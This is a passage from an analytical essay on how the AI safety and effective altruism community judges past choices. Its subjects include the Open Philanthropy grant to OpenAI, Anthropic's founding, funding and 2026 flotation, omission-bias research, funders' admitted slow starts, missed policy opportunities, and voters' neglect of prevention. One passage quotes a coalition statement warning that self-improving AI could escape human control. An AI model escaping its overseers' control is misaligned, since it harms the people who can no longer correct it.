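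The first commenter thought it did, since the original donors had pledged up to $1 billion, and said that investors back labs on the strength of much smaller milestones. Nobody in the thread knew how much of the pledged money OpenAI could have drawn on, so they did not settle the dispute. Still, they were arguing about what would have happened without the grant, and any judgement of the grant depends on that.

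### Anthropic's early money

Former staff interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community.

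Much of Anthropic's first money also came from the AI safety community. Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million round in 2021. Anthropic's other listed investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation later renamed Polaris Ventures. The second round, announced in April 2022 when Anthropic had around 40 people, raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company. Sam Bankman-Fried led it, and the other investors included his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against him.

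Bankman-Fried's companies paid about $500 million for roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. At the end of its first day of public trading, in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion. Later funding rounds would have shrunk the stake, but even 1 per cent of the company was worth more than twice the $8 billion that FTX had been missing.

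People have therefore been able to call the same investment tainted money, a windfall for the victims, and a fortune sold too cheaply. In September 2026, Strom (2026) also revived it as a political attack in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, written for readers of the conservative site HotAir. Anthropic had announced the investment four years earlier.

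### How the verdict on Anthropic moved

In 2022, after Anthropic raised $580 million, Scott Alexander wrote warily about the company on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He noted that most of the money came from rationalists and effective altruists who were persuaded by its promises about safety. OpenAI's early supporters had heard similar promises. He reported that informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already become the kind of company it had warned about, but he thought that if it hadn't, it probably would. He still doubted that the community should start shaming AI companies, because this would do the most harm to the companies that cared about being shamed.

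The round itself was relevant evidence. It showed that Anthropic would need very large sums, and that needing them might change its behaviour.

By November 2023 Alexander was counting the founding of Anthropic among effective altruism's accomplishments, in a list defending the movement after the OpenAI board fired Altman. The firing happened at a different company and gave no information about the 2021 decision to found Anthropic, but it made people want evidence that effective altruists could achieve things.

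In interviews published the next spring, some insiders said that supporting the leading AI companies was one of the field's mistakes, because it had contributed to a race. Again, an outside event had mostly prompted the judgment, since the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT had started the public race.

In *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, a student describes trying Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Its skill at programming made the student doubt whether software jobs would still exist after college. The student went back to the arguments about AI risk, then asked why effective altruists were friendly with Anthropic at all. The release was good evidence that AI was improving quickly, but very little evidence about whether the field would have been safer without Anthropic, since rival labs were improving their models too.

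In March 2025, a *Wired* article prompted another re-examination. burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, objected to remarks in it by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who said that she did not identify as an effective altruist and that the term seemed outdated. The post pointed out that she was married to Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January. Open Philanthropy had already disclosed their engagement in 2017, when it explained its OpenAI grant. The *Wired* interview added evidence about how the company wanted to present itself.

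#### The flotation

The next prompt was Anthropic's possible initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) wrote on 18 September that, since the IPO might be close, it was a good moment to "revisit" why effective altruism is terrible. The essay's evidence was mostly old, including the 2012 lunch at which Will MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, the secret purchase of a large country house near Oxford, and the publicity budget for MacAskill's 2022 book. Only the amount of money at stake was new, because Torres expected the IPO to send billions of dollars to the movement.

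Estimates of that money differ, but it is a large sum for philanthropy. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* estimated that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025, and predicted that their giving would grow along with Anthropic. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Anyone who approves of how effective altruists spend money can reasonably count this giving as a huge benefit of founding Anthropic.

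Critics see the money made from Anthropic as a problem. The day after the company's shares began trading, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that Wall Street had made billionaires and multimillionaires of effective altruists at the company. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* ("Moloch" is the community's name for a bad outcome that competition produces although nobody wants it), a post from inside the movement, makes a narrower and better argument. Safety organisations that depend on money from Anthropic will find it harder to say that somebody should restrain the company, however well it is behaving. Funding is likely to go to groups whose work fits with Anthropic's continued operation, with little for groups that want it to stop.

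This argument does not require anyone to be corrupt, and it concerns a consequence of the founding. But the founders could hardly have foreseen the scale of that consequence in 2021, so it is weak evidence about whether they chose well.

The sharpest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that suited it. The statement ends by calling on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

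The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), rightly advertised a "rare coalition". The signatories included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for building AI faster. Nobel and Turing laureates also signed, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026). People who disagree this much about AI could agree on a short text about one company's honesty, but probably not on a history of how that company was founded.

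The statement's complaints concern recent conduct, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause on its own if the risks grew too great. The statement does not mention 2021, and somebody could sign it and still believe the founders were right to leave OpenAI.

On the day of the flotation, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned that September over safety. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) appeared the same day in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*. Williams argued that the whole effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and he wanted humanists to lead instead. The flotation was the occasion for the article and made the ties easier to see, but Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments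 had been public for five years.

### Foundings that nobody reopens

In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best fitted its idea of a partner. It named Vicarious, a Californian lab, as another possibility, but could not be confident about it because the lab published so little about its research. Vicarious was trying to build general AI, and Moskovitz, a major funder of AI safety, had invested in it several years before the OpenAI grant. The objection that critics make to that grant applies to this investment too.

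Hardly anyone re-examines the decision to fund the AI lab Vicarious. In the thread about the OpenAI board seat, it came up only as an example of how investors treat AI labs, and nobody asked whether it had been right to fund it. The commenter who reread the 2016 correspondence had also sat on Vicarious's board, and described it as a pure research lab for most of its life. It later tried robotics, but the small revenue this brought in lowered its value in the eyes of investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022 for its robotics business.

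A second case is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that began in 2017 and ran a grants programme with Tallinn's money. Two years later it handed the programme to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By 2021, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Tallinn was giving $15 million to $20 million a year, most of it through the new fund and much of it for AI safety. He also led Anthropic's first funding round that year.

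People still argue about the investment. The decision to start the grants programme and then move it may have affected dozens of organisations, but it produced no single result that people would recognise by name. It is hard to say whether the decision was a success, because nobody seems to have checked. Both cases are also easier to find than most, since this report can only use labs and funds that appear in a chronology or forum thread.

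### Whether repeated review is fair

There is a good case for judging the labs repeatedly, because their founders made forecasts that would take years to test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had set out to show that AI can be built carefully and still sell, and to make companies compete on safety. The flotation largely settles the commercial claim. Whether Anthropic has made companies compete on safety is still disputed, and a reviewer in 2026 has several more years of rivals' behaviour to examine than one in 2021 had. Open Philanthropy applied the same reasoning when it scheduled reviews of the OpenAI grant.

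The question also matters to people who are now deciding whether to work for Anthropic, accept donations from its staff or buy its shares, and an assessment from 2023 would not help them much. McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expect public ownership to test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success, so people have a reason to look again in a few years.

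The case against judging these decisions repeatedly is that people's questions follow the latest headline. After Altman's firing they asked whether effective altruists could achieve anything, and after the flotation they asked who had become rich. Few of the verdicts considered what would have happened if the Amodeis and their colleagues had stayed at OpenAI or left the industry instead of founding Anthropic. That comparison is hard, but without it a reviewer can only say whether they like the company as it is today.

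A high share price for Anthropic should hardly change anyone's view of its founding, because supporters and critics alike expected advanced AI to be worth a great deal. Its dropped promise to pause should count for more, because critics had predicted that commercial pressure would weaken such promises, while supporters were betting that Anthropic would resist that pressure better than its rivals. Still, one broken promise doesn't show that the world would have been safer without Anthropic.

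*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that even a careful reviewer might not settle the matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in October 2026 that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Anthropic looks good to people who think competent, careful staff can solve AI safety with roughly its present methods. If the problem is much harder than that, Mowshowitz thinks, the outlook is grim for everyone. Two reviewers who disagree about how hard the problem is could read every email from 2021 and still reach opposite verdicts on the founding.

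## Why failures to act are seldom reviewed

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is easy to criticise because people know the month, the amount, the published reasons, who took the board seat and what became of the company. A failure to act usually has no date, author, budget line or visible result. Foundations keep no record of projects they did not think of, and reporters have no event to cover when nobody starts a project.

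Some failures to act are deliberate, as when a funder rejects a proposal. Someone made that decision on a particular day, even if the name and date stay private. Other failures come from neglect, and even the person involved may be unable to say when they happened. After FTX collapsed, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker received a list of academics who might be worth asking for AI safety proposals. The grantmaker was working full time on applications from people who had lost FTX money, and did not write to the academics. That work tailed off in January, and other projects replaced it. The grantmaker later wrote on a forum that it would have been right to approach at least a few of the academics by February, but that they had never explicitly decided against it.

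### A four-part test

To fairly criticise a failure to act, a reviewer has to show that the option existed, that the people concerned knew about it, that they had the resources to take it, and that taking it was somebody's responsibility. When someone has acted, the action itself settles all four points. For example, nobody has to prove that Open Philanthropy could have funded OpenAI, because it did.

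| Condition | Evidence that would establish it | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A written proposal, a willing founder, a similar project elsewhere | There was nothing good to fund |
| Knowledge | Dated memos, emails or published warnings | It is obvious only in hindsight |
| Affordability | Budgets, staff numbers, what the money went to instead | We had nobody to run it |
| Responsibility | A job description, a mission statement, a promise | That was someone else's job |

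The existence condition can excuse too much. Funders often say that they found nothing good to support, but they can also help to create something worth supporting. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that many of its best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or, in effect, built the organisation themselves. One of its most successful grantees, the research training programme MATS, was a side project of some Stanford-affiliated students when it received its first $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. A funder that says an option did not exist should therefore also show that it could not reasonably have helped to create it.

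The responsibility condition excuses even more failures to act, because the AI safety community has no governing body. If nobody was in charge of explaining AI risk to the public in 2016, for example, then nobody failed to do it. That is a fair answer if a reviewer wants to assign blame, but a poor one if the reviewer wants to know what the community should do next time, because the lack of anyone in charge may be what needs to change.

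### Harm by acting and harm by staying silent

Readers are likely to judge a harmful omission more gently than an action that did the same damage. Psychologists call this omission bias. The standard demonstration is *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991).

In one of their stories, a club tennis player named John is due to play Ivan, a famous professional, in a final with a first prize of $20,000. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John doesn't warn him. In both endings, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins, as John had hoped.

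Spranca and colleagues showed these endings side by side to 57 students and asked how immoral John had been. Thirty-seven (65 per cent) rated his silence less bad than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident lets an innocent driver take the blame, either by lying to the police or by keeping quiet. Thirty-nine students (68 per cent) thought keeping quiet was less bad. Those who saw a difference put it at an average of about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

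Most of the students who judged silence more kindly cited causation as a reason. Of the 26 who did so in the tennis story and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John did more to cause the illness when he spoke. When he stayed silent, they could point to another cause, because Ivan had chosen the dressing himself. There is nearly always another cause to point to when someone in AI safety fails to act. If a dangerous system appears, people can point to the company that built it and the government that allowed it long before they get to a foundation that might have paid for better safeguards.

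The bias also appears when no one means harm. In another experiment, 48 people rated the options in a medical case. An infection had a 20 per cent chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment would remove that risk but had a 15 per cent chance of causing the same damage. Most people correctly rated treatment higher, but in 13 per cent of the comparisons they preferred to do nothing and accept the larger risk. When the experimenters swapped the two figures, so that doing nothing was safer, people preferred the more dangerous treatment only 2 per cent of the time. The pattern was similar whether they imagined being the doctor, the patient or a public health official.

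*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) re-ran the tennis and accident stories with 313 Americans recruited online. Critics had suggested that the bias appears only when people see the two versions side by side, so each person saw one ending per story. People still rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and awarded the victims of actions more compensation. Some of this gap may be reasonable. Participants also thought the person who acted had intended the harm more, although the stories described the same wish in each version.

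Earlier research had found that people regret actions that turn out badly more than failures to act, but participants in the replication thought John and the witness would regret their silence more. The experimenters suggest that participants may have been thinking of regret at not pursuing a selfish aim more vigorously.

In the wider literature the effect is less certain. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 49 results from 21 samples and estimated an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of blame and morality than for people's own decisions. There were some signs of publication bias, though the effect survived most corrections for it. Yeung's earlier summary of the project, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, gave 0.80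 for the same number of samples, so the estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. In the recent replication of the heart-operation experiment, whether the patient lived or died changed ratings of the physician's decision by more than either figure. A visible bad result probably matters more to critics than whether somebody acted, but omissions usually don't produce a visible result either.

These experiments measure how people judge an omission already described to them, which leaves out most of the difficulty of reviewing one. Spranca and colleagues discuss an older explanation, that people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do. They point out that this may matter more outside the laboratory, because experimenters tell participants exactly what the untaken action would have produced.

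People may also choose not to act because omissions are judged less harshly. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory study of generosity, found no omission effect in what people themselves chose to give. However, its discussion describes an earlier experiment in which people dividing money were more likely to let a selfish default stand when somebody could punish them. The stakes in such games are small, but if people in foundations and boardrooms behave the same way, closer scrutiny of actions would make doing nothing more attractive.

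### Two essays about blame

Writers in the community noticed the pattern without running experiments. In *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, Jai (2015) argued that many people behave as if anyone who notices a problem, or has anything to do with it, is to blame for it, even if they improve matters slightly. The name comes from a view in quantum physics that observing a particle changes its state.

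One of the essay's examples is from 2012, when a marketing firm, BBH Labs, paid 13 homeless volunteers in Austin, Texas, $20 a day plus donations to carry wireless hotspots around a festival. Commentators condemned the firm, though nearly everyone else in the country did nothing for Austin's homeless that day and no one condemned them. Another example is from 2010, when New York tested a programme for people at risk of homelessness by leaving a control group without its help. The programme had no room for everyone anyway, but a senior politician accused the city of making guinea pigs of vulnerable people.

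Zvi Mowshowitz built on Jai's essay in *Asymmetric Justice* (2019), which describes justice as a points system. A symmetric system gives points for good actions and takes them away for bad ones, but Mowshowitz thought many people use an asymmetric system that counts only the bad. Anyone who does enough things will eventually do something harmful, so under that system every busy person or organisation ends up looking bad, and the safest course is to do little.

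Readers often cite the two essays together, but the essays make different predictions about omissions. Suppose one foundation gives nothing to AI safety and another gives $50 million when it should have given $100 million. On Jai's account, people will blame the second foundation for the missing $50 million, because it has taken up the problem and could have done more. On Mowshowitz's account, people will blame it only if one of its grants does harm.

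Jai's account fits the criticism of Open Philanthropy better. Forum writers complained for years that it spent too little on AI safety, although it was the field's largest philanthropic funder, and they rarely complained about foundations that had never funded the subject. This is more reasonable than Jai's cases make it look, because Open Philanthropy had said that AI risk was a priority and so met the responsibility condition, unlike the other foundations.

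Mowshowitz's account fits the experiments only in part. Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, found across several studies that blame is generally more extreme than praise. They had firmer evidence that people make finer distinctions when they blame, for example between what somebody thought, wanted and intended. Spranca and colleagues found that some people give extra credit for action. In a story about a runaway train, 10 of 32 participants thought better of a mechanic who switched the train to save a life than of one who left it on a track where the same number of men were already at risk. Nine thought worse of the mechanic who switched.

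Both essays are about blame in general, and their evidence is a handful of chosen cases. Some of Jai's readers disagreed with the diagnosis. One argued that people object to schemes like the one in Austin because they seem to corrupt a value, and would object no matter how much good they did.

### Open Philanthropy's slow start

The clearest admission of a failure to act in AI safety comes from its largest funder, Open Philanthropy. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that the organization had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, but that in retrospect this rate was "too slow". Berger added that it was now "playing catchup" and should have expanded its support earlier and more aggressively.

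Berger gave two main reasons. First, Open Philanthropy had found it hard to hire qualified senior people, and a search for an outside expert to lead the work had failed. Second, it had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and was then slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive, because researchers could now use real systems to test old predictions about dangerous behaviour.

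The four conditions help to separate what Berger admitted from what is still open.

Money was hardly the obstacle. Judging by its later figures, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, directed roughly two-thirds of a billion dollars to all causes in 2024, so technical AI safety received about 7 per cent. Open Philanthropy was short of people to choose the grants. Responsibility is also clear, because technical safety was an established programme with a named manager. It is harder to judge whether Open Philanthropy knew enough to act. It had funded work on AI risk since 2015 and could see that models were improving, but it had reason to doubt that more research money would achieve much. Berger admitted that it held on to that doubt for too long.

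The most doubtful condition is that a missed opportunity existed. Peter Favaloro, who took over the programme in late 2024, addressed this on the forum in reply to a writer who thought the funder had given technical safety surprisingly little support. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the funder back, but said that when staff tried to find out which opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

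In early 2025 Open Philanthropy published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process. According to the March 2026 letter, its technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Good applications evidently appeared once somebody offered money for specific kinds of work. This suggests that counting the projects ready to fund is a poor way to find out how many could exist, though the same applications might not have arrived in 2023, since both the models and the number of trained researchers had changed by 2025.

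Information security was the other omission Berger described. Open Philanthropy had recognised early that somebody ought to stop thieves and foreign governments from stealing the weights of AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it had "probably" been too slow to hire dedicated staff, and the work had lacked a clear owner inside the organisation. The funder therefore fails the responsibility condition, because nobody there had been responsible for the work and so nobody had clearly neglected a duty. The lack of an owner also explains why the omission lasted, since an owner would have been the person most likely to notice it.

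The admission drew very little discussion on the community's main forum, although people may have discussed it elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) had 112 points from readers' votes and three comments there, while the previous year's post (Open Philanthropy, 2024) had 139 points and 24 comments. The forum version of the 2025 review gave the highlights and a link to the full text, so a reader who did not follow the link would have learned that there was a section on AI progress, but not that it contained an admission of error. Still, hardly anyone on the forum asked about the consequences of a funder moving too slowly, by its own account, on what many in the community regard as the most important problem in the world.

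The funder has not said so either. In the March 2026 letter, Berger referred once to "the slow start I discussed last year" and then described the recovery. Berger gave no estimate of the delay's effects and no update on staff for information security. Berger also admitted to having at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues believed, which helps to explain the delay, and wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions.

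The letter also records a choice that a future reviewer might call an omission. Berger warned that giving on AI might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might do better to spend their limited time creating new organisations that could use far more money later. Anyone reviewing that decision in 2030 will at least know its date, author and reason.

### Policy and the chances missed in 2025

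People rarely admit to failures to act. A common complaint, shared by some people interviewed about the field's mistakes, is that the AI safety community turned to policy and public outreach too late. This is only partly true of policy, since Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CSET in 2019. But Open Philanthropy's AI governance team did not issue its first open call for proposals until 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, the best-known attempt to reach the public, dates from 2023.

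Some people at Open Philanthropy doubt that louder campaigning would have helped. Luke Muehlhauser argued in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. The examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, chip export controls and AI companies' safety policies. Muehlhauser accepted that public argument might be necessary but thought it was only a small part of the work. This view is not neutral, because Muehlhauser's employer had funded a good deal of behind-the-scenes work. Others can, however, check the results cited.

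Berger's 2025 review shows how hard it is to judge a failure to act. Governments had less appetite for AI safety rules in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required risk assessments, and an organised lobby against regulation appeared, on a scale Berger had not predicted. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in avoidable ways, and whether the community could have prepared better for a fight. The first question is easier to examine because the original version of the California bill, which Berger thought had mobilised some influential opponents, is available to read. There is no similar record of the preparations the community did not make.

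In early 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, listed four missed opportunities from 2025 in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*. The first was strong and timely regulation, since industry lobbying had weakened the laws that passed in California and New York. The others were large-scale safety research, large-scale auditing of AI companies by outsiders, and serious preparation against misuse, such as advance orders for vaccines and a systematic effort to repair open-source software.

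Brundage's list does well on the knowledge condition because it does not rely on hindsight. In late 2024 Brundage had already written that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. The list does badly on responsibility. Brundage mostly wrote that "we" had lost time, but governments cut public health spending and lawmakers accepted the weaker bills. Advocates had pushed for stronger rules and lost, which is better described as a failed action than as an omission.

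In the entry on research, Brundage said that much safety research was short of money and that society did not treat it as urgent, though he noted efforts to fund it better. By its own accounts, Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants that same year, 2025. Brundage could still be right, because $157 million is small next to what companies spend on making AI more capable. But it would be hard to say that the field's main funder failed to act on research that year.

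The claim about auditing comes closest to being checkable. Brundage thought that if governments had created demand for audits sooner, there might have been enough auditors by late 2026 to examine hundreds of companies on a full range of risks. Instead, he thought, auditors would have to concentrate on a narrow set of risks at a few dozen leading companies at most. Brundage runs AVERI, an organisation that works on such audits, so he has unusual knowledge of the subject and a stake in the answer.

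Before listing missed opportunities, Brundage remarked that dwelling on them is not usually very productive and promised to be brief. That makes sense for somebody trying to get a law passed before an election. So one of the most explicit lists of omissions in the field is a few paragraphs long, and its purpose was to persuade readers to act in 2026.

### When "we should have done X" cannot be wrong

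A claim that the community should have done something earlier is easy to defend whatever the evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had acted sooner. People on both sides can fit the same events to their view without saying what would change their mind. Someone who thinks public outreach should have started in 2016 can say that the attention paid to the 2023 letter shows how ready people were to listen, and that the 2024 backlash happened because the community had not built support in time. An opponent can read the letter as proof that outreach had to wait for ChatGPT, and the backlash as proof that campaigning does harm.

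Failures to act are also hard to review because there are so many of them. A reader of Jai's essay pointed out that if omissions count as causes, every event has infinitely many causes. By that reasoning, a poor family in Detroit loses its electricity because the city cut it off, because you did not send $100, and because Bill Gates didn't either. A critic can always find something else that a funder did not do, to which the funder can reply that it could not have done everything.

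A claim that someone failed to act is easier to check if it names who should have acted, when, with roughly how much money, and what would be different now. "The community should have taken policy seriously" is too vague. "Open Philanthropy should have hired an information security lead in 2021, and would then have funded at least five research groups by 2024" could be checked by looking for five groups that wanted money and did not get it. Finding none would be evidence against the claim.

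Refused proposals are the best material for reviewing failures to act, since an application proves that the option existed and that the funder knew about it. It is usually also easy to show that the funder had the money, because it made other grants the same month. A reviewer could follow up on the applicants. Some will have found money elsewhere, and their results would show roughly what the first funder turned down. A reviewer could also compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways.

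Few people outside the funders can review a funder's rejections, because applications are usually confidential, as the Future Fund's were. There are good reasons for this, since a public rejection could damage the applicant's career and might discourage honest applications. Rejected applicants can describe their own cases, but they have an interest in showing that the funder was wrong, and they cannot see the proposals that beat theirs.

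Outsiders can sometimes see when a funder refuses a whole category of work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, was for a time unwilling to support work on whether AI systems have moral standing. It also limited which right-of-centre AI policy groups it would fund. In an update on the forum, Berger said that Good Ventures was now open to work on AI moral standing that Open Philanthropy recommended, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre policy work case by case. The responsibility condition is hard to apply here because Berger's organisation advised and the donors decided. A reviewer would have to find out whether staff had wanted to recommend grants that the donors would not make. In the 2025 review, Berger acknowledged that the spread of grants across causes did not reflect what Open Philanthropy's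 leaders would recommend without constraints.

### How omissions come to light

Most of the omissions described here became public when the same body changed course. Berger admitted the slow spending in the document that announced a new technical safety team and a call for proposals worth at least $40 million. Good Ventures' limits became public in June 2024, before it relaxed them, because Berger announced on the forum that it was withdrawing from some areas. That was also a change of course, and the post drew more than 140 comments. Unlike these omissions, a change of course has a date and an announcement, and a new budget line lets people compare the year before with the year after. When the change is a correction, the omission is also easier to admit, because the body has already begun to fix it.

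Outside pressure can also produce an answer, as when Favaloro replied to the forum writer. But a critic has to know enough to ask, and Open Philanthropy was unusual in publishing so many of its grants. A funder that never changes its mind has no occasion to say it was wrong. If most admissions follow a change of course, the known omissions will mainly be ones that somebody has already begun to correct, and the ones still doing damage will remain unknown.

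According to an argument made on the EA Forum in 2026, when money becomes plentiful, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong things to failing to fund the right ones because they do not fit the methods grantmakers use to compare proposals. Will MacAskill had made a similar point during the boom of 2022. Grantmakers have to justify decisions in advance, and a well-specified project is easier to justify than an unusual one. Each rejection may therefore be defensible, but together the rejections leave whole approaches untried.

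Money is becoming more plentiful. The BusinessDay column *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it* describes an interview in which Berger expected Coefficient Giving to grow by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027. That would take it from just over $1 billion in 2025 to about $2.3 billion in 2027. Austin Chen's remark about errors of omission in FTX's regranting was also about a time when money was plentiful.

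The argument better supports the claim that abundance removes an excuse for omissions than the claim that it causes more missed opportunities. Good projects also go unfunded when money is short, and perhaps more of them do, but a poor funder can say that it could not afford them. A rich funder cannot, so more omissions will pass the four-part test even if the community misses no more opportunities than before. Bad grants also remain harmful when money is abundant. A project that provokes a backlash or speeds up dangerous research does the same damage whether the funder is rich or poor, and a funder in a hurry may approve more such projects.

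Funders can run short of staff as well as money. Berger attributed the slow year to a lack of people, and the 2026 letter still describes grantmakers' time as scarce. A funder whose budget doubles while its staff grows by a third has less time to consider each unusual idea. The forum argument therefore includes recommendations to give budgets to more outsiders with varied backgrounds and to train new grantmakers.

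It also recommends that funders agree on what would count as success when they make a grant, and check the results after six to twelve months. That would be useful, but it applies only to projects that received money. Although the argument is about the danger of omissions, nobody would have the job of going back to the proposals that funders turned down.

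## Why successes go unnoticed, and which ones do not

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that an unreleased AI model can help people make a dangerous pathogen, and the company removes that ability before release. The public gets a model that doesn't help with pathogens, as it would have if the model had never had the ability. The evaluator may have written a report, but the company probably keeps it confidential, and journalists have no event to cover.

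Quiet years are also weak evidence that prevention works. Suppose a safety programme would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent if it works, and an observer gives it a 50 per cent chance of working. Ten years without a disaster are 90 per cent likely if the programme works and 82 per cent likely if it doesn't, so they should raise the observer's confidence to only about 53 per cent. If there is a disaster during those years, the observer's confidence should instead fall to 34 per cent. People who pay more attention to rare failures than to uneventful years are therefore partly right, because failures are stronger evidence.

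### Voters and disaster preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured how much credit American voters give for prevention in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They collected presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 and records of disaster damage for nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. For each county, they added up federal spending in the three years before each election on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. Their statistical model compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or often floods could not distort the result.

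When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Overall, about $27,000 of relief won one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness spending prevented far more damage than it cost. Damage in an election cycle was about 0.105 per cent lower where preparedness spending over the previous two cycles had been 1 per cent higher. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra 1 per cent of spending, or $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage, which is $7.37 for each dollar. Flood defences also last longer than one cycle. Assuming they lose 6 per cent of their value each year, and discounting future savings at 4 per cent, Healy and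 Malhotra put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar. This is an average for past projects, and the next project would probably save less, since governments tend to do the most urgent ones first.

Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which is evidence against the idea that they ignore preparedness because they don't know which president to thank. They didn't respond to especially large projects either. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not shared benefits such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra also suggested that voters cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the new levee, but they did not test this directly and had no data on news coverage.

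They did find a possible exception in Project Impact, a federal programme that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million in the late 1990s to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9 per cent better in participating counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day as an earthquake near Seattle. Supporters said the programme had helped to limit the damage.

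Later research is evidence against the conclusion that voters care only about relief. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report two national surveys in which large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and favoured hypothetical candidates who supported it. Many people brought up prevention before the researchers mentioned it. State and local ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues think voters may give no credit for preparedness because they rarely hear about it, while relief comes straight after a disaster that is already in the news. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment with state legislators and the public, people were equally interested in preparedness and relief.

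Which explanation is right matters for prevention work. If people don't value prevention, publicity will achieve little, but if they never hear about it, organisations could get more credit by describing their work. The surveys make the second explanation more plausible, though favouring prevention in a survey is easier than remembering it when voting. Neither line of research deals with AI, where even an informed voter would struggle to tell which harms were coming.

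### Scott Alexander's list

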